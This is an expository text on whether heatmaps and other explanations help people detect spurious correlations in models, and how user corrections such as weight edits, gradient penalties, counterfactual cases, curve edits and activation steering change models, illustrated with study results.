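To measure how often people notice a fault, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) built such models for *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. For one, they placed every bird in the training images against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. Heatmaps from most of the methods they tested highlighted the background.

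For another model, they gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. The heatmaps were little help here, because the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a network that had learned the correct label.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's answers and heatmaps, and said on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three kinds of heatmap, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

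| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most testers of the model that relied on the background said the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Testers rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, and overwhelmingly cited its answers, rather than its heatmaps, as the reason. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the answers because they could recognise the dogs themselves. Everyone saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how well people would have done without them.

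Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) filled that gap in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned only some participants that the model might rely on a spurious signal. One group saw only the model's answers, and the others also saw one of three explanations: a SmoothGrad heatmap, the training images that had most influenced the answer, or concept scores, which measure how much the output depends on a feature that the user names in advance, such as stripes.

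| Median recommendation (1 to 5) | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, since no group without one clearly rejected the faulty model. Clear rejection is a strict standard, and the heatmaps do seem to have made people hesitate. People who saw heatmaps rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while people who saw only answers rated the two the same or preferred the faulty one. But a median rating of 3 means that the typical participant was undecided about a model that nobody should have used. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it.

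### Why an unsuspected fault is harder to find

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray can choose X-rays that have the tag, generate explanations for the diagnosis that usually accompanies it, and check whether they highlight that corner. A more direct test is to add the tag to images that lack it and count how often the model's answer changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to confirm the faults they had planted. The answer changed to the class associated with the tag more than 85% of the time in the models they called faulty and less than 10% of the time in those they called sound.

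An engineer who doesn't suspect a problem doesn't know which images to inspect. If 2% of X-rays have the tag, someone who inspects ten has about an 18% chance of seeing it. Heatmaps of the other X-rays can't highlight the tag because it isn't in them. The engineer also has no heatmap from a sound model for comparison, so an odd pattern may look normal.

Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A score below about 0.4 means weak similarity, and one above 0.75 means high similarity.

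| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Dog photographs, plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog photographs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On the dog photographs, the maps highlighted the tag about as strongly whether or not the model used it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs. They trained some networks on data in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, some on data in which half of each did, and some on pictures with no watermarks. The watermark helped predict the animal only in the first group's training data, and that group's performance fell sharply when the watermark stopped being predictive. Yet all five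 attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. Whether the picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while the training data explained at most 3%.

An expert who objects to a highlighted watermark may therefore be objecting to something the model ignores. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, points out that an unexpected heatmap can come from a flawed model or a flawed explanation, so the faithfulness tests described earlier have to come first.

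Some faults are not visible in an explanation, so a radiologist could study a heatmap for a long time and find nothing wrong. None of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested could reliably show that a model relied on a blurred background. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) identifies the strength of the scanner's magnet as a spurious signal in breast scans, and this signal affects the whole image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images that gave human experts no visible clue.

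People can look for unsuspected faults by having a program sort many heatmaps into groups of similar ones, then reviewing a few groups instead of thousands of images. *Ensuring medical AI safety* applied this method to a model that detects melanoma. One unusual group consisted of photographs in which the microscope had produced a black circle around the lesion. The method depends on the heatmaps, so it can pass on their false alarms.

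### True details that hide the basis

Other information on the screen can distract people from what a model bases its predictions on, even when all of that information is accurate. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass. Its 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone will pass.

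Each of 83 online participants judged eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the decision and a note about who had made the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, a higher proportion than in either of the other groups. People with the most information followed the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest. Three of the 83 participants partly identified what drove the decisions, and none identified it fully.

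The researchers deliberately left out importance scores, which they say would have revealed the reliance on race and gender, so the experiment is not evidence against attributions. It shows how easily people assume that a model uses the sensible inputs they can see, such as grades. Showing similar candidates made this worse because the display gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions. The predictions would have shown Black men failing every time.

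The participants in these experiments were students, people with some experience of machine learning, or members of the public. Jabbour's study is the closest test of professionals. In it, heatmaps that highlighted signs of age did little to restore clinicians' accuracy. The study measured their diagnoses, so some clinicians may have noticed the odd heatmaps without knowing what to do about them. The apartment-price experiments suggest that people looking for a model's faults notice more than people who are only using it.

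### When the program selects the cases

People can only notice faults in the cases they see. Many systems that learn from users select the cases on which the model is least certain, explain its predictions, and have a person correct them. This saves effort but leaves out cases on which the model is confident and wrong. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) call the resulting false impression "narrative bias" in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*.

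They illustrate it with an artificial map of 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters. A model that starts with about ten examples learns the few red clusters among them and labels the rest of the map blue with high confidence. The program then keeps selecting points at the edges of the clusters it has already found for the user to label. The model's predictions and explanations there soon become good, and the user concludes that it works everywhere.

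In a second paper, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, define the bias as a difference:

narrative bias = average error on the cases shown − true error rate over all cases

If a user sees 50 cases and the model is wrong on 5 of them, the error rate in those cases is 10%. If the model's true error rate is 30%, the cases understate it by 20 percentage points and make the model look much better than it is.

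They propose showing the user a global explanation, such as a set of 5 to 30 rules that summarise the model, and letting the user choose the cases. One rule predicts death for hepatitis patients aged about 39 to 48 whose level of one enzyme is above a threshold. A doctor could quickly judge whether that rule makes sense and supply a patient who contradicts it. The method found most of the red clusters in simulations, but the users were simulated too, and in the most favourable version they always went straight to the region where the model was weakest. Real doctors would have to find that region, and reading rules takes more effort than checking one case at a time. A rule may also summarise the model too roughly to reveal the fault.

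### Surprising inputs that are valid

An expert who objects to an input may be wrong. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained models on Amazon reviews and found that the word "problems" predicted a positive review, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. The word "fit" predicted a negative review of a car part. Customers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't. Both patterns held on new reviews, so deleting these words would remove useful information.

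The researchers gave 300 people different tools for understanding such words. A pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word was enough for people to tell whether it suggested a positive or negative review, but they did not find the chart helpful or trustworthy. Example reviews and common phrases helped them explain why the word did so. Combining the chart with either the examples or the phrases worked best.

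People also make the opposite mistake and accept a meaningless input. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment by Schuff and colleagues in which participants saw reviews with random words highlighted and invented reasons why those words mattered.

Conflict with expert knowledge is therefore a reason to investigate an input, not to delete it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) has a language model search for planted flaws by querying clinical models. Its instructions count as a problem any effect "whose direction contradicts medical knowledge", but they also warn that a model may have learned something true that nobody knew. Three steps help to tell the two apart:

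1. Change the input, keep everything else the same, and run the model again. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of such faults, calls this counterfactual testing. If the output never changes, the highlighting may be a false alarm, unless another input is acting as a back-up.
2. Read training cases that contain the input and work out why it predicts the answer.
3. Ask whether that reason will still hold where people will use the model, and test the model on data from there if possible.

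| Input | Why it predicts the answer | Will the reason hold in use? |
|---|---|---|
| "Problems" in a positive review | Satisfied customers report having none | Yes |
| An author's name in a post about atheism | The same people post often in one newsgroup | Not on other websites |
| Snow behind a wolf | The researchers chose the photographs that way | No |
| Asthma as a sign of low risk | Asthmatic patients went to intensive care | Only while they still go there |

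New data would settle the first three cases but might not the last. Records from another hospital would probably show the same low death rate among asthmatic patients, because doctors there also treat them intensively. Asthma is a valid input for predicting who will die under present care, but using it to decide whom to admit is dangerous. To notice the problem, a user has to know both how hospitals treat asthma and what the model is for.

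## How a user's correction to an explanation changes a model

When a doctor objects to a model's use of an input, such as a patient's ID number, someone has to translate the objection into a change to the cases, labels or numbers used in training, because a training program works only with these.

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, studied the objections people raise when their feedback is unrestricted. They gave 13 students with no background in computer science printed emails from the energy company Enron. Each email came with the folder a program had chosen for it, such as "Resume" or "Enron News", and a rule, a list of keywords or a similar email to explain the choice. The students wrote 331 suggestions for improving the program on the printouts.

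| Kind of suggestion | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words | Treat "changes" and "policy" as signs of Enron News | 53% |
| Change a word's weight | Put "payroll" ahead of "year" | 12% |
| Read the text differently | Recognise a web address | 10% |
| Combine words | Look for a first and last name together | 5% |
| Use relationships | File a reply with the message it answers | 4% |
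| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | Drop the default rule | 16% |

The researchers estimated that existing algorithms could incorporate about half of these suggestions. Many of the others depended on facts the program did not have, such as who chaired the company.

The students disagreed with the program about 28% of the messages and were themselves wrong about 6%, judging by where the emails' owner had filed them. Some of their complaints were about the explanation rather than the model. One student objected that "points" was the only keyword linking two messages, but the classifier had used every word and the display showed only the most heavily weighted words the messages shared. Acting on that complaint would have meant changing the model because of a fault in the display.

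A developer can act on an objection by changing the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) or the model's parameters (the numbers it has learned). *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an official who says that a project serving more people should be more likely to get funding. The developer can add or remove cases, penalise models that break this rule, or consider only models that obey it. These three methods may produce different models from the same request.

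### Changing a weight

EluciDebug, the email sorter mentioned in the first section, lets users change a parameter by dragging a bar. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built it on a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how common each word is in each folder. To score a folder, the classifier multiplies together its figures for the words in a message, along with the folder's share of all messages. It estimates each word's figure as follows:

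probability of a word in a folder = (p + F) / (sum of all p + sum of all F)

F is the number of times the word has occurred in that folder. The pseudo-count p is a number of imaginary occurrences, usually 1, that keeps the probability above zero for a word that has never occurred there. Dragging a word's bar up raises its p.

Suppose the classifier uses 10 words, which occur 40 times in total in the hockey folder and 40 in the baseball folder. One of them, "ice", occurs three times in hockey and once in baseball. The user thinks "ice" should count for more and raises its hockey p from 1 to 11.

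| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Ice" in hockey | (1 + 3) / (10 + 40) = 0.08 | (11 + 3) / (20 + 40) = 0.233 |
| "Ice" in baseball | (1 + 1) / (10 + 40) = 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Another word, seen 4 times in hockey | (1 + 4) / (10 + 40) = 0.10 | (1 + 4) / (20 + 40) = 0.083 |

The user gets the change they wanted, but every other word's probability in the hockey folder falls by a sixth, because the word probabilities in a folder must add up to 1. A message that contains four of the other words and previously had an even chance of going to either folder now has about a 33% chance of going to hockey. Even a message that contains "ice" becomes slightly less likely to go to hockey if it also contains six of the other words.

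A correction can also nearly disappear as the user labels more messages. If all the counts grow tenfold and p stays at 11, the probability of "ice" in hockey falls from 0.233 to 0.098. EluciDebug prevents this by raising p in step with F. Kulesza and colleagues wanted the system always to apply users' feedback, partly because earlier research on learning thermostats had found that people stop giving feedback when a system seems to ignore it. But raising p also keeps a mistaken correction from fading as evidence accumulates.

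To help users catch unwanted effects, EluciDebug marks every message whose predicted folder has just changed, shows whether the program's confidence has risen or fallen, and lets users undo any number of edits. Users can also add or remove words, and in the researchers' experiment they added an average of 34.5 and removed 8.2, including most of the 10 the program started with. This fits the earlier finding that people mostly want a program to use different words.

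Dragging a bar works because each word has its own number in the model. An image classifier has no single number for snow that a user could turn down, so a correction has to be made through training.

### Penalising the use of an input

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had users mark the inputs that should not matter and changed the loss function to discourage the model from using them. For an image, the marks form a mask, A, with a 1 for each irrelevant pixel and a 0 everywhere else. Each image can have its own mask, which is necessary if the snow is in a different place each time. Training then minimises the sum of three terms:

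loss = Σ −log(probability of the right answer) + λ₁ Σ (A × gradient)² + λ₂ Σ (weight)²

- The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. It is close to zero when the model gives the right answer a probability near 1, and large when that probability is small.
- The second term penalises wrong reasons. The gradient here is that of the model's log probabilities, added over all the possible answers. Multiplying by A removes the unmarked inputs, so the model pays only for its sensitivity to the marked ones.
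- The third term is a standard one that keeps the network's weights small.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. Suppose one network recognises a digit from a grey square in the corner of the image and gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. A second network uses the digit's shape and gives the right answer a probability of 0.90. The first term is 0.01 for the first network and 0.11 for the second, so ordinary training would favour the first. But if the first network has a gradient of 0.05 at one marked pixel and λ₁ is 1,000, the penalty adds 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 to its loss, and training favours the second network instead.

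Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a shaded square in a random corner. In the training images, the square's shade depended on the digit, while in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, a network scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares in all the training images, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on ordinary digits.

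They did not require large gradients on the inputs that should matter. A model can rightly have a small gradient there when it is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They also preferred using a penalty to deleting the marked inputs, because people may mark them imprecisely.

Developers usually choose a setting like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on validation data. This method fails if the validation images contain the same telltale squares, because the network that relies on the squares will score best and the developer will conclude that no penalty is needed. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. If λ₁ is far too large, the penalty outweighs the term for correct answers, and the network does no better than guessing.

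The method also needs enough marked cases. On a set of small coloured images that two different rules could classify equally well, the network switched rules only after the researchers marked about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty were enough when every training batch included some marked images. The method works only for models that have gradients, which excludes decision trees. The penalty can also miss an input that matters, because the gradient for that input can be close to zero.

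When nobody knows which inputs to mark, the same loss function can produce several networks for an expert to compare. The program trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains another network that has to avoid them, and repeats. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already matched the accuracy of a network trained without the squares. The expert then picks the network that uses the most sensible inputs. This is often easier than marking pixels, but the expert still has to notice the fault.

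### Adding cases that contradict the model

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turn corrections into new training cases, so their method works with any model that a developer can retrain. The method, called CAIPI, is a form of explanatory interactive learning, in which a model explains its outputs and users correct the explanations as well as the answers. It repeats these steps:

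1. Train the model on the few cases that already have labels.
2. Select an unlabelled case, usually one the model is unsure about.
3. Show the user the model's answer and a LIME explanation.
4. If the answer is wrong, ask for the right one. If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, ask the user to mark the inputs that should not matter.
5. For each marked input, make several copies of the case in which that input varies and the label stays the same.
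6. Add the case and its copies to the training data, and train again.

If a user objects to a model's use of the snow behind a wolf, for example, the program can copy the photograph and replace the snow with random colours or the background of another wolf photograph. Each copy is still labelled "wolf", so snow becomes a less reliable guide to the answer. If the user marks three inputs and the program makes five copies for each, the correction adds 15 training examples.

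Teso and Kersting tested the altered copies on pictures of clothing with misleading squares like those added to the digits. Accuracy rose from 48% without corrections to 82% with one altered copy of each training image. With more copies, accuracy exceeded the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty. The researchers generated these corrections themselves and assumed they were correct and complete, but a real user's corrections might not be.

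The effect of corrections also depends on the model. In a task where two rules both fitted the data, the researchers tried to push a standard linear classifier towards one of them. The corrections barely affected the classifier, because it could satisfy them while still using both rules. A version that favours few inputs moved clearly towards the intended rule.

CAIPI has no way for a user to say that an input matters, but less than the model thinks. Because the label never changes when the marked input does, the copies push the input's influence towards zero. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, solve this problem by letting the expert state what the attribution should be. The program then replaces the input with its baseline value and subtracts the correct attribution from the output:

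new case = (same inputs, with xᵢ at its baseline; correct output − correct attribution of xᵢ)

In the lender example from the first section, an applicant who earns 60,000 and has missed two payments should score 54, and the second missed payment should account for −10 of that. Michiels and colleagues' method would add an otherwise identical applicant with one missed payment and a score of 54 − (−10) = 64, which matches the lender's formula. Marking missed payments as irrelevant would instead add that applicant with a score of 54, which would teach the model that missed payments don't affect the score.

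This method requires the expert to know much more. A loan officer may know that missed payments should count against an applicant, but not that they should count for 10 points relative to the average. The researchers took the correct attributions from a model they already had in most of their experiments, though they also tested rough ones based on their own knowledge of who survived the sinking of the Titanic.

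CAIPI also uses the explanation only when the model's answer is right. *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) lets users comment on an explanation whether the answer is right or wrong. If a skateboard detector mistakes a skier for a skateboarder, the user can mark the patch of the image with the skis as evidence against "skateboard". The program finds the 50 images with the most similar patches, labels them all "not skateboard", gives these labels less weight than ordinary ones, and retrains the detector. The user can therefore give advice about skis even though the detector has no input called "skis".

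However, the new labels are guesses, and some will be wrong. For example, a researcher who asks a paper recommender for more about "BERT", a language model, does not want papers about the gene of the same name. LIMEADE therefore gives more weight to cases that resemble the one the user commented on.

Lee and colleagues tested LIMEADE on 20 image classifiers, each trained on only two labelled images, with an average accuracy of 66.8%. Adding two more labelled images raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while simulated advice about two images raised it by 9.3. When the classifiers started with ten labelled images, advice added only 0.6 points, compared with 0.9 for extra labels. Advice is therefore most useful when a model has so few examples that it can learn a coincidental pattern, such as every cat in the training data being black.

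LIMEADE was also built into a public website that recommends computer science papers. The site shows four terms under each paper, with buttons to ask for more or less of each. In a simulation based on users' logs, this advice improved the recommendations, but not detectably more than rating a similar number of papers. In a separate study, 21 people tried the site with and without the terms. All 21 felt more in control with the terms, and 17 trusted that version more. Because the other version had no explanations, some of the extra trust may have come from seeing the terms rather than from being able to act on them.

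The website also had a feedback loop. Once a user approved a term, it influenced the recommendations more and so appeared in more explanations. Because there was room for only four terms under each paper, the explanations became less varied and gave the user fewer new terms to correct.

### Editing curves and concepts

In an additive model, a developer can change the effect of an input without retraining. Each input has its own curve, so editing the curve for age doesn't change the others. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets people select part of a curve and flatten it, draw a straight line across it, make it rise or fall steadily, or delete its effect.

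A doctor on the team worked with researchers to edit the additive pneumonia model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. They made three changes:

- They deleted the effect of asthma, so that having it neither raises nor lowers the predicted risk.
- They smoothed out a sudden rise in risk between the ages of 86 and 87, which could have led hospitals to refuse care to slightly younger patients.
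- They flattened the curve above the age of 100, where the predicted risk dropped to that of a patient 30 years younger.

GAM Changer shows how each edit changes a model's accuracy and which people it affects. The last edit changed the predictions for two of the 28 patients it covered. Both had survived, but the edited model classified them as likely to die. The 28 patients were disproportionately women, because women live longer.

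These figures help catch accidental mistakes, but they can't show whether the asthma edit was right. The team checked the model against 5,000 patients from its own training data, and the original asthma pattern would look accurate for any patients who had received the same care. Deleting the effect is also only a cautious guess, since asthma may well increase the risk. And if another input, such as a drug for asthma, carries the same information, its curve will still lower the predicted risk.

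Edits can reflect values as well as medical knowledge. In a model that predicts whether children need treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the doctor raised the risk for very low blood pressure readings. Many of these readings were probably measurement errors, but he preferred some false alarms to missing a sick child. Wang and colleagues consider false alarms more harmful in prostate cancer screening, so the same reasoning could favour the opposite edit there.

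Experts may also disagree about whether a curve is wrong. Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The model gave lower scores to people with almost no debt, and five of the seven thought this made sense because such people have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five still raised the scores, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third said he would want to consult finance experts first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

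Images lack ready-made inputs such as age, so a concept bottleneck model first detects named concepts in the image, then works out its answer from those concepts alone. The melanoma system of Chanda and colleagues has this structure, and it diagnoses melanoma only if it finds at least two signs of the disease. If it reports black dots and an irregular pigment network, but a dermatologist sees that the "dots" are hairs, removing the dots leaves only one sign and would change the diagnosis to a harmless mole.

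That correction fixes one diagnosis, and the system will probably mistake hairs for dots again. To change the model, a developer has to use the dermatologist's correction as a training label for the part that detects dots. Teso and colleagues list several similar methods, which add a penalty to the loss function when a model relies on the wrong concepts. Both kinds of correction work only on concepts that the designers included. If the model has no concept for a ruler beside the lesion, a dermatologist can't tell it to ignore the ruler.

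### Choosing inputs and training cases

The simplest correction is to remove an input and retrain the model. Several of the data scientists in Wang and colleagues' study already did this at work. One removed inputs after domain experts said the curves for those inputs made no sense, and another worked at a company where a legal compliance team decided which inputs to keep.

Removing an input stops the model from using it directly, but the model may still get the same information from other inputs. Suppose a lender has always approved applicants from wealthy postcodes and rejected everyone else, and 90% of applicants have either both a high income and a wealthy postcode or neither. If the lender deletes the postcode and retrains the model on those past decisions, the model can use income instead and reproduce 90% of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether income is a fair reason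 for the decision. A new list of influential inputs would show that the postcode was gone, but not that income was standing in for it.

A developer can't delete snow from a photograph as easily as a column from a table, but can choose training photographs in which snow reveals nothing about the answer. Take the pictures from Clark and colleagues' experiment in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. With 100 of each animal, a developer could keep:

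| | With watermark | Without watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 20 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| Cats | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 |

Half of the remaining dog pictures and half of the remaining cat pictures have a watermark, so the watermark no longer helps the model tell dogs from cats. Balancing the pictures this way discards 120 of the 200. Giving the rarer combinations of animal and watermark more weight in training would keep all 200, but the model would then depend heavily on 40 pictures.

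Filtering the training data fails when the spurious input and the answer always occur together. In Ribeiro and colleagues' training set, removing the snowy pictures would have removed all the wolves. The developer would need new photographs or altered copies of the existing ones, like those CAIPI makes.

Chen and colleagues found that researchers have many ways of changing training data but seldom design them for experts without technical training. If a doctor says that a hospital's tag on an image should not affect the model's prediction, the developer still has to decide which images to drop, reweight or alter. A poor result may therefore be due to the developer's choices rather than the doctor's objection.

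### What the user of a language model can change

A chatbot's users usually can't retrain the model, edit its weights or filter its training data. They can change the text it receives, including their instructions, the documents they attach and the notes the application has saved about the user. If a tool such as ContextCite traces a false statement to an outdated document, the user can remove the document and ask again. This may correct the answer, but it doesn't change the model or the answers other people get.

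Telling the model to ignore the document is less dependable than removing it. When a developer deletes a curve from an additive model, the input can no longer affect the prediction through that curve. But an instruction is another input, which the model may not follow, and the reasons the model gives may not show whether it did. To check, the user would have to remove the document anyway and compare the answers.

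*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype chatbot that runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older model with downloadable weights. A dashboard beside the conversation shows the model's internal estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The user can click an arrow to change an estimate, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

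To build the dashboard, the researchers specified the characteristics of imaginary users and had language models write thousands of conversations with them. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity. To read the user's gender, for example, the program adds the sentence "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and applies a probe to the activity at the last word.

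Changing the estimate reverses the process. A probe's weights define a direction in the network's internal activity, such as the direction from "female" to "male". The program pushes the activity along it while the chatbot writes its answer:

new activity = old activity + N × direction

The researchers set the strength N to 8 and applied the push at ten of the network's layers. For each characteristic, they asked 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and pushed the estimate in opposite directions. GPT-4 tried to match each answer to the direction of the push.

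| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the probes built for reading | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Success in changing answers with those probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Success with separate probes built for control | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The probes that best revealed the model's estimate were therefore not the best for changing it. The researchers used separate probes for the display and the controls, so a user who clicks an arrow adjusts something slightly different from what the dashboard measures.

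An edit can also change more than the user intends. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With socioeconomic status set to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user who made that change to get cheaper suggestions would have received false information. The method also assumes that the model represents the four characteristics independently. If it doesn't, changing one may alter another.

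Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used the dashboard to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the probes' accuracy on the invented conversations. Over all turns, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

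The dashboard could faithfully display the model's estimate of a user even when that estimate was wrong. One man saw that the model had classed him as female, which apparently explained why it was recommending dresses. He needed to know this to correct the recommendations.

Nearly half the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Participants tended to trust the chatbot more when its picture of them was accurate, but finding stereotypes often reduced their trust.

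Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to have the controls (6.0). But the researchers did not measure whether the edited answers were better, and the participants were a small, mostly highly educated group who may not be typical. The controls left the underlying bias in place. One woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said it made her sad that the best settings did not match who she was.

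## Whether users' corrections improve the model, and what correcting does to trust

A developer can change a model in response to an expert's objection, but the changed model may be no better. The expert may have deleted a useful input, or the model may have replaced a bad input with a worse one.

Simulated corrections can produce large gains, as they did on the pictures of clothing with misleading squares. But the researchers had planted the squares, so they knew exactly what to correct. Real users have to notice a possible fault, decide whether it is one, and express the correction in a form the program accepts.

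Testing users' corrections fairly requires held-out data, so researchers often split their data into three sets. They build the model on the training set, measure each version on the development set while someone is still changing the model, and keep the test set hidden until the changes are finished. If users can see the test score while they edit, they can adjust the model to suit the test cases, and the score no longer predicts how the model will do on new ones.

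### Editing words or labelling messages

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug, the email sorter with an adjustable bar for each word, on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The sorter had to separate messages about hockey from those about baseball. It started with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. For 30 minutes, 40 people used the full version, where they could see explanations, edit words and label messages, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, where they could only label messages.

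The researchers scored each sorter with F1, which combines precision (the share of messages filed under a sport that belong there) with recall (the share of that sport's messages that the sorter finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect sorter scores 1.

| | Word edits and labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 gain per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
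| Final F1, short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1, every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People who could edit words built better sorters and gained about twice as much from each action when the sorters used the short list of words that people worked with during the experiment. Their lists averaged about 36 words, while the other group's sorters always used ten. The extra length probably matters little, because the researchers' tests found no improvement between 10 and 50 automatically chosen words.

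The result reversed when the researchers rebuilt the sorters using every word in the labelled messages. This analysis used people's labels but not their word edits, so it mostly shows the advantage of having 182 labels instead of 47. It also makes the word edits look less valuable, because the editing group's labels alone, with all the words available, gave a slightly better sorter (0.87) than their labels and edits had given with the short list (0.85).

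Editing was still the faster way to start. The labelling group was never ahead after the same number of actions, whichever word list the sorter used. Which method is better therefore depends on how hard labels are to get. Anyone can recognise a message about hockey in seconds, but labelling a medical image may require a specialist or a biopsy.

The experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing explanations from the benefit of acting on them, because the editing group could do both. That group understood the sorter better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how it worked, compared with 10.4 for the other group. Most of the difference came from knowing that the sorter also used words with no obvious connection to the topic. People who understood the sorter better tended to build better ones, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

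### Tuning a model to a visible score

EluciDebug had no development set. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) say in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* that this weakness can lead users to overfit. A model overfits when it adapts to chance patterns in a particular set of cases and so does worse on new ones. A person editing a model can cause this by keeping changes that happen to suit the cases they can see.

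To find out how common this is, Wu and colleagues recruited 25 students and researchers who had taken a machine learning course or built models themselves. Each worked on a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The training set had 400 reviews, the development set 100 and the test set 2,500.

The program showed 56 of the most informative words one at a time, with examples of how reviewers had used them. It also showed the classifier's F1 on the development set with and without each word. The participant kept or removed the word, and the program updated the classifier before showing the next one.

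| Average F1 | Before | After 56 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Development set (visible) | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test set (hidden) | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The fall on the test set could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the four-point gain that participants had seen on the development set.

A simple example shows how such a gain can arise. Suppose eight words make no difference to the classifier's performance on new reviews. But on one set of 100 reviews, removing any one of the first four words happens to raise the score by one point, and removing any one of the other four lowers it by one. If the effects add up, a user who removes only the first four words will raise the score on those 100 reviews by four points, but the classifier will be no better on new reviews.

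The participants' decisions agreed with the score for only about 30 of the 56 words. They rated the score's importance at 1.96 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for their own knowledge of whether a word was positive or negative. The strength of a word's sentiment influenced their decisions about three times as much as the score did. In a separate experiment, 100 online workers chose in much the same way, so training in machine learning did not seem to change people's strategy.

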